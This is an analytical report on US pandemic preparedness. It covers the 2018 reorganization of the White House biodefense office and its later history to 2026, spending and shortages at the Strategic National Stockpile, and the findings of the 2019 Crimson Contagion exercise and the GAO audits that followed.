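Critics raised concerns about the reorganization well before the pandemic. In May 2018 Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Hall but worried that her team would now have to handle epidemics along with North Korea, Iran "and everything else". Ron Klain, Obama's Ebola coordinator, predicted that epidemic work would "always take a back seat" and that the staff would drift toward working on deliberate attacks. In June J. Stephen Morrison (not Tim Morrison) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, wrote in *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (2018) that it was no longer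 clear which senior official would lead the response to a dangerous outbreak. In November 2019 a study from the same institute recommended restoring the directorate.

Both sides agree that Bolton ended the separate directorate, Ziemer left without a successor, and most of the specialists stayed on the NSC staff, at least at first. The popular claim that Trump fired the whole team is wrong. USA Today rated it partly false because some members resigned and others moved to different units, according to KFF's *USA TODAY Fact Checks Claim Trump Fired ‘Entire’ NSC Global Health Unit*. Tim Morrison's claim that nobody lost a position is too generous, since Ziemer's post disappeared.

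Whether the merger weakened the government is a matter of judgment. An unnamed administration official probably described the effect best in May 2018: "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains." Tim Morrison's list of achievements shows that the staff kept working, and the order on influenza vaccines is evidence against Klain's prediction about deliberate attacks. But the list doesn't show that the new arrangement was stronger. The merged directorate deserves only part of the credit for the biodefense strategy, because Ziemer had been overseeing it before he left and the White House published it about two months after Morrison took over.

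The directorate existed to provide leadership. The departments already employed many people who understood epidemics. Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel who studies biodefense, counted about 60 Senate-confirmed officials with biodefense or outbreak duties in 2015, none of whom did that work full-time. Ziemer's post was one of the few senior White House jobs devoted to it.

### The National Biodefense Strategy and its committee

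On September 18, 2018, the White House published the National Biodefense Strategy, which Congress had ordered in 2016. It covered natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks in one plan, with five goals and more than 240 activities. A presidential memorandum issued the same day set up a Biodefense Steering Committee of eight department and agency heads, chaired by the secretary of health and human services (HHS). A team based at HHS, with staff from many agencies, was to do the daily work. The national security adviser kept the lead on policy, although some critics implied that the White House had handed everything to HHS.

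Under the plan, each agency would first list its biodefense programs. The HHS team would then look for gaps and duplication, and the agencies would agree on joint guidance for their budget requests. Nobody had done this across the whole government before. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had been asking for focused leadership and a common strategy since 2011. The officials GAO interviewed generally thought the process was well designed.

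GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) nevertheless found that agency officials did not know how the committee would make decisions, particularly decisions to move resources from one agency to another. For example, the inventory might have shown that the country needed more laboratory capacity and that the Defense Department could most easily spare the money. HHS officials pointed to existing procedures for settling such questions, but the auditors found no clear account of who would make the decision or enforce it. The agencies also had no agreed method for analyzing the inventory, or for counting the hospitals, laboratories and other resources that the federal government does not own.

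Having the health secretary as chair made this harder. Bernard told Roll Call that a health secretary "has no sway over the secretary of Defense", who usually wouldn't even return the call. The health secretary, Alex Azar, delegated the coordination to Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response. Kadlec had held Bernard's old job in the Bush White House and knew the subject well, but an assistant secretary at HHS has less influence over other departments than a presidential aide.

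GAO published its findings on February 19, 2020, when the virus was already in the United States, and HHS accepted all four of its recommendations. The National Biodefense Strategy would have been slow to take effect even without a pandemic. The Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* reports that GAO expected the fiscal year 2022 budget, due in February 2021, to be the first to show any results. The strategy was therefore too new to have failed or succeeded by January 2020. It had given the government a list of biodefense activities and a committee, but nobody below the president had clear authority to make the departments pay for what was missing.

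### What an intact directorate could have changed

In January 2020 the NSC staff still included biodefense specialists. If the old directorate had been kept, the staff would also have had a senior director who worked only on biological threats, and a direct line to the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser.

A senior director might have made the most difference in testing. The CDC's first test kits were faulty, and for weeks few other laboratories could test for the virus. A senior director could have asked in January what the government would do if the CDC's test failed, and could have brought HHS and the FDA together to clear other laboratories sooner. Cameron said her old office would have pushed for action on testing, protective equipment and laboratory capacity. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so acting even slightly sooner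 can matter.

The directorate could also have passed the findings of the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise to senior officials, who seem not to have received them. Roll Call considered this possibility and concluded it was unclear whether a dedicated office would have done better.

The office could not have prevented other failures. It could not have made Chinese officials share information. It also could not have filled the stockpile in January, because it had no budget and the stockpile had needed years of purchases. Above all, it could only advise. A senior director can get a warning to the president sooner, but the president may still choose not to act.

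James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, went further, arguing that the NSC would play only a minor part in a pandemic anyway because HHS leads the response. But only the White House could settle a dispute between HHS and FEMA over who was in charge.

The 2016 directorate never faced a pandemic, so its effect can't be tested directly. In 2014, the White House had no such office, took months to grasp the scale of the Ebola epidemic, and then had to appoint Klain in a hurry. In 2005, it had a biodefense office and published a national strategy for pandemic influenza. Both cases suggest that these offices help with planning and with the first weeks of a response, though neither proves it. Cameron herself wrote that nobody could assess the full effect of the 2018 decision. A reasonable guess is that an intact directorate would have saved between a few days and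 a few weeks on testing and supplies, if the president had let it work, and that the country would still have had a severe epidemic.

### An office created by law

Congress tried to end the cycle of closures with the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022, which required a permanent pandemic office in the White House. President Biden launched the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in July 2023. According to AABB (2023), an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine, the office took over the work of the White House COVID-19 and mpox teams, and Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general, became its first director on August 7. He came from the NSC staff, where he had been senior director for global health security and biodefense.

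OPPR led the domestic response to avian influenza, Marburg virus and a new strain of mpox. It also mapped spending on vaccines, drugs and tests across all government departments, and wrote a new playbook for outbreaks. *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a July 2026 news report from NOTUS, puts the office's peak size at 15 employees in 2024, while a former leader of the office wrote in the online magazine Think Global Health in 2025 that it had more than 20 experts.

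The second Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025, and all six had left by the end of June. The law required the office to exist but did not require the president to staff it. According to the article in Think Global Health, Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and biosecurity expert, ran a small biosecurity directorate on the NSC staff and was never the office's director, although several news outlets reported that he was. He resigned in July 2025, which left both the office and the directorate empty.

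For about a year the White House had little or no dedicated staff for pandemics, which hurt some of the slow work that attracts little attention. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. The rules had not appeared by July 2026, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible for them kept leaving.

The White House began to rebuild its biodefense offices in July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo. It put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of OPPR and brought Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, back to the NSC staff. Former officials considered both well qualified but thought two people were far too few. A White House spokesperson said that the National Security Council, Homeland Security Council and Domestic Policy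 Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) has since requested records that would show which outbreak plans the administration is using.

The Ebola outbreak is a partial test of how much these offices matter. The United States committed money at least as fast as in earlier Ebola outbreaks, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026). So a government can pay for a response quickly without a full pandemic office. KFF could not yet determine the effects of the other changes, including the closure of USAID, the foreign aid agency that had sent disaster teams to earlier outbreaks.

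The dispute of 2018 has returned in a new form. In September 2026, *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, from the Washington policy institute the Atlantic Council, cautioned against treating every reorganization as a sign of decline. It argued that moving pandemic work into the NSC made sense because a separate OPPR had split that work from the rest of biodefense. But as many as 30 White House staff had worked on biological threats by the end of the Biden administration, and at times since then nobody had worked on them full-time. The Atlantic Council recommends adding NSC staff for biodefense and putting the national security adviser in charge of it. The current adviser, Marco Rubio, is also secretary of state.

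## The Strategic National Stockpile and what biodefense money bought

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's reserve of medical supplies, a network of warehouses with vaccines, antibiotics, antitoxins, ventilators and protective equipment. States can draw on it when their own supplies run out or when they need a product that nobody sells commercially. Its contents were worth about $8 billion in December 2019, according to the *Testimony of Gregory Burel* (2020). Burel, who had directed the stockpile for almost 13 years, testified to a Senate committee after he retired.

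Congress started the stockpile with $51 million for fiscal year 1999, as a reserve against chemical and biological attacks. Officials later added antiviral drugs for influenza in 2003, portable 250-bed medical stations in 2004, and general disaster supplies after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Burel called this expansion "mission gallop" and said funding had not kept pace.

### How officials choose what to buy

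The secretary of homeland security determines which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents pose a "material threat" to national security. HHS then works out which medical products people would need after exposure. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, an expert group from HHS and other departments, recommends what the stockpile should hold, including products for pandemic influenza.

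In a 2022 audit, Denigan-Macauley described how the group worked until 2017. Its specialists ranked each product by how critical it was, how many threats it could be used against, how well it worked, and how easy it was to maintain and use. They based the recommended quantity on a scenario, such as how many people would need treatment after an attack.

The recommendations took a long time to affect purchases because work on a federal budget begins three years ahead. For their 2016 review, officials counted the stock as of March 2016. They finished the review in May 2017, and it guided purchases for fiscal year 2019. In between, stockpile staff turned the recommendations into a spending plan, senior HHS officials decided what to leave out, and the department asked Congress for the money. If Congress provided less than requested, the staff cut the plan again.

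Every purchase also commits part of later budgets, because the products expire. Drugs lose potency, and the straps and filters of masks deteriorate. One anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox pill after seven. If a full stock of a four-year vaccine costs $400 million, officials have to replace a quarter of it every year, for $100 million, to maintain it. They can sometimes delay this by testing old products with the Food and Drug Administration and extending the expiry dates. About a third of the stockpile's recent spending went on costs other than products, such as storage.

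A commercial distributor avoids some of this waste by selling its oldest goods first. In 2022 officials told Denigan-Macauley that they had no legal authority to sell anything from the stockpile, so they could not recover the cost of masks by selling them to hospitals before the masks expired.

### The N95 shortage

N95 respirators are fitted face masks that block most airborne particles. The government released 85 million of them from the stockpile during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, according to *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, a March 2020 Washington Post story reprinted by The Press Democrat. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* describes two releases that add up to 98.5 million. Either figure is most of the 100 million that the government had originally planned to stockpile.

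Congress had paid for those respirators with emergency money and, according to Burel, never renewed the funds to replace them. In mid-2009, the manufacturers' trade association called for immediate restocking. An association of state health officials repeated the request in a federally funded report in 2010.

Most of the protective equipment in the stockpile just before COVID-19 dated from the H1N1 response, and HHS made no purchase of such equipment above $1 million between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. Stockpile staff tried to make the old masks last and commissioned a study of whether expired ones were still safe and effective.

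The stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators in December 2019. HHS said in March 2020 that it also had 5 million expired ones. Senior officials did not seem to know the number well. The assistant secretary in charge of the stockpile told a Senate committee that it held 35 million, and other officials corrected him.

HHS estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion masks in a severe pandemic. *Mask or no mask for COVID-19* summarizes a model by Carias and colleagues, who assumed an influenza outbreak that infected 20 to 30 percent of the population. They calculated a need for 1.7 to 3.5 billion respirators in the base case, and as many as 7.3 billion at the highest demand. The HHS estimate matches the top of the base-case range.

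The stockpile's 12.6 million respirators were 0.36 percent of the 3.5 billion that the country would need, or about one for every 280. The Press Democrat's figure of 1 percent includes 30 million surgical masks, which fit loosely and protect the wearer less. The table shows how long different stocks would have lasted if hospitals had used 3.5 billion respirators at a steady rate over a year.

| Stock of N95 respirators | Number | Share of 3.5 billion | Days of supply |
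|---|---|---|---|
| On hand in December 2019 | 12.6 million | 0.36% | 1.3 |
| The same, plus the expired masks | 17.6 million | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| If officials had also replaced the 85 million from 2009 | 97.6 million | 2.8% | 10 |
| On hand in February 2022 | 626 million | 18% | 65 |

A stockpile fully restocked after 2009 would thus have covered about ten days of national demand. It would have lasted longer in March 2020, when the worst outbreaks were in a few cities, and given manufacturers some time to expand. But a stock of that size could not have replaced a large increase in production.

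### What the money bought instead

HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, excluding emergency COVID-19 funds. According to Denigan-Macauley, nearly $3.5 billion of this, or about three-quarters, went to vaccines and drugs for anthrax and smallpox, which officials feared mainly as weapons. Four of these products, all from one manufacturer, cost $1.7 billion, over a third of the $4.8 billion. Masks, gowns and other protective equipment received about $6 million, or 0.1 percent.

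Officials could not have spent all this money on masks. About $1.5 billion came from Project BioShield, which pays only for defenses against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and $477 million was emergency funding for Ebola. The stockpile's own appropriations supplied the other $2.7 billion.

Even so, officials could probably have afforded to replace the respirators they used in 2009. If each had cost a dollar in bulk, 85 million would have cost $85 million before storage, about 3 percent of that $2.7 billion. At the same price, a stock of 3.5 billion would have cost more than the entire $2.7 billion.

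### The argument over priorities

Burel defended the stockpile's spending to the Senate, saying that the law requires it to give priority to products that are not available commercially. Mask manufacturers have plenty of ordinary customers, but hospitals do not normally buy anthrax vaccine. If the federal government stops buying it, the manufacturer may stop making it, and the country would then lose both the vaccine and the money it spent developing it. The 2016 review named five products that officials should keep buying to sustain production, and four of them were for anthrax or smallpox.

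The anthrax letters had shown that the danger of an attack was also real, and federal officials had formally determined that anthrax and smallpox were material threats. Some of the specialized products proved useful even without an attack. During a botulism outbreak in Ohio in 2015, the stockpile was the only source of the antitoxin patients needed. In 2022, officials used its smallpox vaccine against mpox, a related disease.

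The argument against these priorities is that the stockpile's planners were relying on the market to supply masks in a pandemic, the kind of emergency in which it was most likely to fail. After an attack or a hurricane in one region, officials can buy masks from suppliers elsewhere. But in a pandemic, hospitals around the world need masks at the same time, and governments may keep the masks made in their own countries.

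Critics can also argue that the specialized purchases limited later choices. Companies have little reason to develop a rival product for one main customer, and weak competition tends to keep prices high. An HHS office also pays companies to develop new emergency medicines, which the stockpile has usually been expected to buy and to replace when they expire. HHS estimated that doing so while maintaining the existing stock would cost $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2022, but Congress provided $845 million. Some officials did try to save money by proposing, in the stockpile's annual reviews, smaller holdings of anthrax vaccine and, in 2015, of anthrax antibiotics too.

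Burel's argument justifies buying anthrax and smallpox products before masks, but not spending so little on masks, especially after the fairly mild 2009 pandemic showed how quickly they could run out.

### Budgets in the 2010s

The stockpile's budget looks tighter by some measures than by others. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that funding, including emergency funds and transfers, declined overall from 2010 to 2017. Denigan-Macauley counted only regular appropriations, which rose after a low of $522 million in fiscal year 2013. By either measure, the budget was far too small for the quantities that the expert group recommended. One official in the preparedness office said that meeting all the recommendations would cost billions of dollars more each year.

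Burel blamed a lack of appropriations, but presidents seldom asked for much more money. In most years from 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration had requested. Stockpile officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that when the CDC ran the stockpile, they could not request an increase without taking money from another CDC program. The requests that reached Congress therefore understated the need.

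### The 2018 transfer

On October 1, 2018, HHS moved the stockpile from the CDC to its preparedness office, ASPR, which had no plan for integrating it. ASPR officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had held planning meetings in March and August 2018, but could not produce any record of them. During the pandemic, stockpile staff had to stop to teach their ASPR colleagues how to allocate masks. They also had to switch between CDC and ASPR computer systems.

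The preparedness office was reorganizing the expert group at the same time, partly because its members found decisions too slow. The group did not meet from 2018 to 2020. Officials skipped the legally required reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019 and kept buying from the 2016 list. They told Denigan-Macauley that the reorganization had left nobody responsible for the reviews.

The inspector general's auditors partly blame these missing reviews for the shortages of 2020, but the timing makes that doubtful. Because a review guides purchases about three years later, the 2017 review would have applied to fiscal year 2020, which began only three months before the pandemic. The earlier reviews, which officials completed with the expert group's full participation, had not led to significant purchases of masks either. The transfer and the lapse in reviews made the stockpile harder to run in an emergency,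 but masks had already been short for about eight years when HHS transferred the stockpile.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Planners relied on a market that was largely abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that much of the world's protective equipment came from China and other parts of Asia that the virus hit early. Federal reports after H1N1 and Ebola had stressed the need for domestic factories that could meet demand in an emergency, and the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise exposed the same weakness.

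Most American hospitals used "just-in-time" purchasing, which saves money in normal years by holding only enough stock to meet expected demand and relying on frequent deliveries. Manufacturers did the same with their raw materials. Many states had kept their own stockpiles before 2009, but Burel said these were among the first programs states cut when public health funding fell.

Hospitals relied on their suppliers, and states relied on the federal stockpile, whose managers planned to buy masks from the hospitals' suppliers. Each decision was reasonable for the organization that made it, but together they left the country with almost no spare supply. When demand jumped in 2020, some hospitals bought protective equipment from paint stores, auto body shops and beauty salons.

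The stockpile's staff efficiently distributed what they had. Between March 11 and March 24, 2020, they shipped about 90 percent of the supplies useful against COVID-19, including some 12 million N95 respirators.

### The stockpile since the pandemic

COVID-19 reversed the pattern of spending. In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, HHS committed $6.1 billion in emergency funds to supplies for the stockpile, including about $5.5 billion for ventilators and protective equipment. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95 respirators, more than twice its new goal of 300 million, which officials had set as a 90-day supply. Other stocks were well below their goals, with 79 million gowns and coveralls against a goal of 265 million and, in March 2022, 740,000 nasal swabs for testing against a goal of 54 million.

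Now that the stockpile is larger, replacing expired supplies is a problem again. Manufacturers commonly give N95 respirators a shelf life of about five years, so many of those bought in 2020 and 2021 would have expired by late 2026 unless officials had already used them. A program that began in January 2022 drew 400 million masks from the stockpile to give to the public for free. Stockpile officials warned that year that they would need more staff to manage the rest. Only two people in the branch responsible for protective equipment were experts in it.

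In a 2024 GAO audit, Denigan-Macauley found problems in how the stockpile's managers worked with states and tribes. In July 2026 GAO confirmed that these governments now have written guidance on what the preparedness office and the CDC each do, and counted one of its recommendations as met.

The harder problems remained unresolved in April 2026, when the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed all six recommendations from its 2023 audit as open. One recommendation, which the preparedness office accepted in 2023, was to reduce the risk from foreign suppliers and just-in-time deliveries when deciding what to buy each year.

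## The Crimson Contagion exercise of 2019

In August 2019, five months before the CDC announced the first American case of COVID-19, federal officials rehearsed their response to a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. The exercise shows in unusual detail what the government knew about its own weaknesses before the pandemic.

### The series and the scenario

ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, designed Crimson Contagion as practice for an emergency in which FEMA would not be in charge. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes four events. HHS staff held an internal discussion exercise, called a tabletop, on January 23 and 24, 2019. Chicago and Illinois officials took part in another tabletop in April, and federal departments met for a seminar in May. The last event, from August 13 to 16, was a functional exercise,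 in which agencies carry out their coordination tasks in real time in response to a simulated emergency.

Twelve states and 19 federal departments and agencies took part in August, along with the NSC, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 15 tribal nations and pueblos. More than 35 operations centers opened for the exercise, and a team at HHS played the parts of absent states and companies.

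In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home with it. It spreads easily between people, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The government's stored H7N9 vaccine was made for older strains, so it can serve only as a first dose to prepare people for a better-matched vaccine. Some antiviral drugs work against the new strain. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die.

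COVID-19 eventually killed about twice that many Americans, though over several years, so the planners had the scale roughly right. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, when the health secretary had already declared an emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. In the real outbreak, day 47 fell on about March 8, 2020. Starting that late let participants practice a full national response, but it skipped the weeks in which a government has to find its first cases. None of the headline findings is about laboratory testing, one of the worst American failures of early 2020.

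### A lead agency that could not give orders

Federal plans from 2017 and 2018 made HHS the lead agency in an influenza pandemic, with FEMA in support. When FEMA leads, as after a hurricane, it can assign a job to another department, such as flying in supplies, and pay for it from the Disaster Relief Fund. HHS had no comparable way to assign work or pay for it, even under a 2016 presidential directive that allowed a department like HHS to lead the response to an unusual threat.

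Older laws did not fill the gap. Under the Economy Act of 1932, HHS could ask other agencies for help if it reimbursed them, but it had little money for that and could not request services that it had no authority to obtain. The main public health law gave the health secretary control of some medical resources in an emergency, but not those of the military. A directive from 2003 still made the secretary of homeland security the lead official in domestic emergencies.

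Some participants thought these rules meant that HHS led the whole response, and others thought HHS led the medical work while FEMA managed the wider consequences. Participants followed the second interpretation during the exercise, but FEMA kept asking HHS for guidance on non-medical matters and often received no answer before the exercise ended. On August 15 the NSC staff held an online meeting with 24 departments and agencies, and participants still did not know which agency was in charge.

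The same confusion appeared in 2020. For *Biodefense* (2021), an audit of a decade of exercises and the early COVID-19 response, GAO interviewed officials from six FEMA regions and ten states. Officials from five of the regions and eight of the states described problems coordinating emergency managers with health officials. Crimson Contagion had assumed that FEMA would not lead, but in March 2020 FEMA took over the overall response from HHS, which had led it for about two months.

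### Disaster funds and the $10 billion

The Stafford Act, the disaster relief law, lets a president declare either a "major disaster" or a more limited "emergency". Its definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, so HHS concluded that disaster funds would probably be unavailable. An emergency declaration seemed possible, but a governor normally has to request one. A president had declared emergencies over a disease only in 2000, for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely.

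That forecast was wrong. On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, and by mid-April he had approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states. Congress had not changed the act's definition of a major disaster. The obstacle was doubt about what the law allowed, which the president could resolve in a day.

Participants in the exercise put the cost of manufacturing vaccines at $6.2 billion, with several billion more for antiviral drugs, protective equipment and syringes. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the new strain. A public health emergency fund existed in law, but Congress had rarely put money in it. HHS would have to ask for a special appropriation, which could take two months or more to arrive, and other countries would be buying the same supplies in the meantime.

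Congress moved much faster than that in 2020. The White House asked for $2.5 billion on February 24, and 11 days later, on March 6, Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion. The longer delay came before the request, which the White House made almost five weeks after the first American case. With a standing fund, HHS could have started buying without waiting for the White House to decide that the situation was serious enough to ask Congress for money.

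The $10 billion is about 0.2 percent of the approximately $4.65 trillion that Congress eventually provided in response to COVID-19, according to Government Executive's *Agencies have only completed about half of GAO’s COVID-19 recommendations* (2024). But most of the larger sum was economic relief, and some of it would have been needed even with an earlier start on masks and vaccines.

States had a smaller version of the same problem. During the exercise, Illinois and Chicago asked to redirect money from two federal preparedness grants, one for health departments and one for hospitals. HHS and the CDC agreed orally for 30 days but never in writing, so they could not use the money. Colorado asked for guidance on the health department grant and received none. In 2026 GAO was still recommending that HHS set up a mechanism to coordinate the two grant programs.

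### Masks, syringes and vaccines

HHS found that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough vaccines, drugs, N95 masks, needles, syringes and almost everything else it would need in an influenza pandemic. Imports would not make up the shortage, because world production would also fall short.

This finding matched the events of 2020 more closely than any other, as GAO reported widespread shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies that year. Vaccines were a partial exception. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, and companies made hundreds of millions of doses in the United States over the following months with extensive federal funding.

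Participants also could not work out whether the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, would help in a pandemic. The after-action report is inconsistent. HHS includes responding to an influenza pandemic in the law's definition of national defense in one passage, but later objects that the definition does not explicitly cover health care resources. A presidential decision again ended the argument when Trump directed HHS on March 27, 2020, to use the act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

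HHS also had no standard form for states to request supplies, so states wrote what HHS called "essay-style requests", and officials struggled to tell what they wanted. Many requests received no acknowledgment, so states sent them again, and the duplicates slowed the process further. One state thought its full allocation of ventilators from the stockpile was already set aside and had planned on receiving it, but HHS refused after making its own assessment of conditions there.

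### Two briefings for the White House

Senior officials had agreed before the exercise that HHS would write a single briefing for the NSC, covering the whole government. HHS, the CDC and FEMA prepared a template for it. HHS sent its briefing on the first day. On the second day FEMA also sent its own, using its usual format and mailing list for disasters, and some of the information differed from HHS's. Top officials did not know which version to use.

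FEMA staff seem to have followed their normal routine rather than the new agreement, which few of them had practiced. HHS and FEMA also tracked requests for information in separate systems that did not connect, which made matters worse. When a question reached the health desk at FEMA's coordination center, staff typed it into the HHS system, watched for an answer, and typed the answer back into FEMA's system.

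The exercise matched the 2020 response only in part. Homeland security officials told GAO that FEMA and HHS staff worked in the same center during the pandemic, which the officials considered an improvement. Data from the states was often incomplete and inconsistent, as the exercise had suggested it would be. But the most visible conflict was between the White House and federal health officials, who gave the public contradictory information. Crimson Contagion had tested whether agencies that wanted to cooperate could do so, and it offered little preparation for open disagreement at the top of government.

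### What officials could have fixed in time

ASPR had a draft of the after-action report in October 2019. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who had directed the exercise, dated his cover message December 9, and the final version's title page is dated January 2020. The findings changed little between versions. The draft, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, says the supply chain "cannot" meet demand in a global pandemic, while the final summary says it "may not". The draft also describes only "some" states as unclear about how HHS would distribute the stockpile. HHS changed this to a majority after meeting with the states again.

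The public saw none of this until March 2020, when The New York Times published the draft. HHS released the final report that September in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

Officials therefore had written findings about three months before the first American case, and had finished the exercise about two months before that. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that they had no time to act before the pandemic began. Lack of time is a good defense for some of the gaps but not for others. The table separates the gaps that needed action by Congress from those that needed only an order or an agreement. The judgments about timing are estimates.

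| Gap | Who could close it | Possible by January 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing briefings | NSC staff, HHS and FEMA | Yes, by enforcing what they had already agreed |
| Conflicting directives on who leads | The president, by order | Yes |
| Doubt about the Stafford and Defense Production Acts | Government lawyers, in written advice | Yes |
| No standard form for requesting supplies | HHS, which could adopt FEMA's form | Yes |
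| Unclear rules for redirecting grants | HHS and the CDC | Yes |
| No money for HHS to pay other departments | Congress | Unlikely |
| No $10 billion fund | Congress | Unlikely |
| Too few domestic factories | Congress, HHS and manufacturers | No, this takes years |

Officials could have made the quick repairs in the fall of 2019, which would have saved time and confusion the following March. The repairs would not have produced any masks, however, and to have more by then, the government would have had to act years earlier on similar warnings, such as those that followed H1N1 in 2009. In a related effort, Trump signed an order in September 2019 to modernize influenza vaccines, requiring HHS to estimate the cost of expanding domestic vaccine production.

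The report's recommendations on authority, money and supplies set no deadlines, and many call only for an agency to "consider" a change. Several of those on scarce supplies do not specify which agency should act.

### Other exercises of the period

An earlier American exercise took place on January 13, 2017, a week before Trump's inauguration. Officials from the outgoing Obama administration led their successors through several hypothetical emergencies, including an influenza pandemic. Politico reported in March 2020 that about two-thirds of the Trump officials who took part had since left the administration.

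The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran two exercises for audiences beyond government. In Clade X, in May 2018, former officials and other experts played the members of a National Security Council facing an engineered virus that killed about 150 million people worldwide. In Event 201, in October 2019, the center, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation asked business leaders and public officials to respond to a fictional coronavirus that passed from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. A coronavirus was an obvious choice for a scenario after SARS and MERS, though some people later took Event 201 as a sign that its organizers knew COVID-19 was coming.

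These three exercises were discussions, like the tabletop exercises that opened the Crimson Contagion series. A discussion is a cheap way to make senior people face hard choices, such as whether to restrict travel. It is unlikely to reveal that two agencies' computer systems do not connect, or that a state will send the same request three times because nobody has replied. Crimson Contagion exposed such problems because staff had to do their jobs with the systems they would use in an emergency. Britain's 2016 Exercise Cygnus was also a large influenza rehearsal.

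### Why exercise findings go unused

The United States regularly rehearsed biological emergencies. GAO counted 74 such exercises between 2009 and 2019, almost seven a year, each involving at least two federal departments or agencies. Of the 71 whose scenario was known, 24 were about deliberate attacks, 22 about natural influenza, 13 about other natural human diseases, and 12 about diseases of animals or plants.

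The exercises often left out the problems that later mattered most. The after-action reports for 28 of them listed the capabilities that participants were testing, and none listed supply chain security. State officials told GAO that nobody had rehearsed an emergency as long as COVID-19, with high unemployment and lasting economic damage. Officials from one state said it would have helped to practice a scenario with severe shortages and no vaccine.

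Exercises kept finding the same problems. GAO studied 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and found 155 problems that involved more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or sharing information, and these appeared throughout the ten years. GAO chose the 19 reports by hand, so the proportions may not hold for all 74 exercises, but the pattern fits what happened in Crimson Contagion and in 2020.

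According to GAO, the main reason was that nobody collected the results across departments, looked for common causes and checked whether anyone had fixed them. Each department head was responsible for that department's corrections. This works for a fault inside one agency, such as an outdated mailing list, but not as well for a question such as whether HHS or FEMA is in charge, because neither can answer it alone and each can reasonably wait for the other.

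Some findings were lost. GAO could obtain detailed records for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For some of the others, the responsible agency had never written an after-action report, and for others it could not find one. Public health associations said that lessons did not pass from one administration to the next. Secrecy probably contributed to the problem. HHS told recipients of the Crimson Contagion report to share it only with people who needed to know, and to lock it away when unattended.

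Federal officials said they had struggled to win support for large biological exercises before COVID-19, and some local governments in one state thought it was a waste of time to rehearse for something they believed would never happen. Chris Currie, who directed the GAO audit, told Federal News Network that agencies spend a lot of time and money on reviews after disasters, then often fail to fix the gaps they find.

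Homeland security officials gave GAO a more favorable account. They said that each exercise tends to take up problems found in the previous one, and that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009. Some evidence supports this. FEMA and other agencies used lessons from H1N1, Ebola, Zika and several exercises when they revised the federal plan for biological emergencies in 2017, and in March 2020 officials could adapt an existing pandemic plan instead of starting from nothing. But these are improvements to plans, which agencies can rewrite with their existing staff and money. Most of the findings that went unused required someone to give up authority or Congress to spend money.

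In *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an outside panel formerly called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel, judged that the government had also ignored or only partly addressed most of the commission's recommendations before COVID-19. The 2018 biodefense strategy was one recommendation the government did carry out.

### What became of GAO's recommendations

In 2021 GAO made the same four recommendations to Homeland Security, Defense, HHS and Agriculture. It recommended that the departments work through the 2018 strategy's Biodefense Steering Committee to define the capabilities that a major biological emergency requires, set priorities for exercises, report results consistently, and monitor those results together to find the causes of recurring problems. Defense agreed in part, and the other three departments agreed.

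None of the 16 recommendations led to the system GAO wanted. In October 2022 the Biden White House issued a new biodefense strategy that eliminated the committee and its working team, and nobody took over their duties. The status list for GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) now marks all 16 as "no longer valid". Under the new strategy the White House was to lead the work, but its pandemic office later had no staff for about a year.

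GAO's follow-up report, *Biodefense* (2023), found that agencies still did not routinely monitor exercise results together, and that 21 of GAO's 29 biodefense recommendations remained open in March 2023. By August 2024, agencies had carried out about half of GAO's 428 COVID-19 recommendations.

The idea of joint monitoring predates these audits. In February 2009, two months before H1N1 influenza reached public attention, GAO recommended that HHS and two other departments regularly review assessments of outbreaks that spread from animals to people and look for common problems. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

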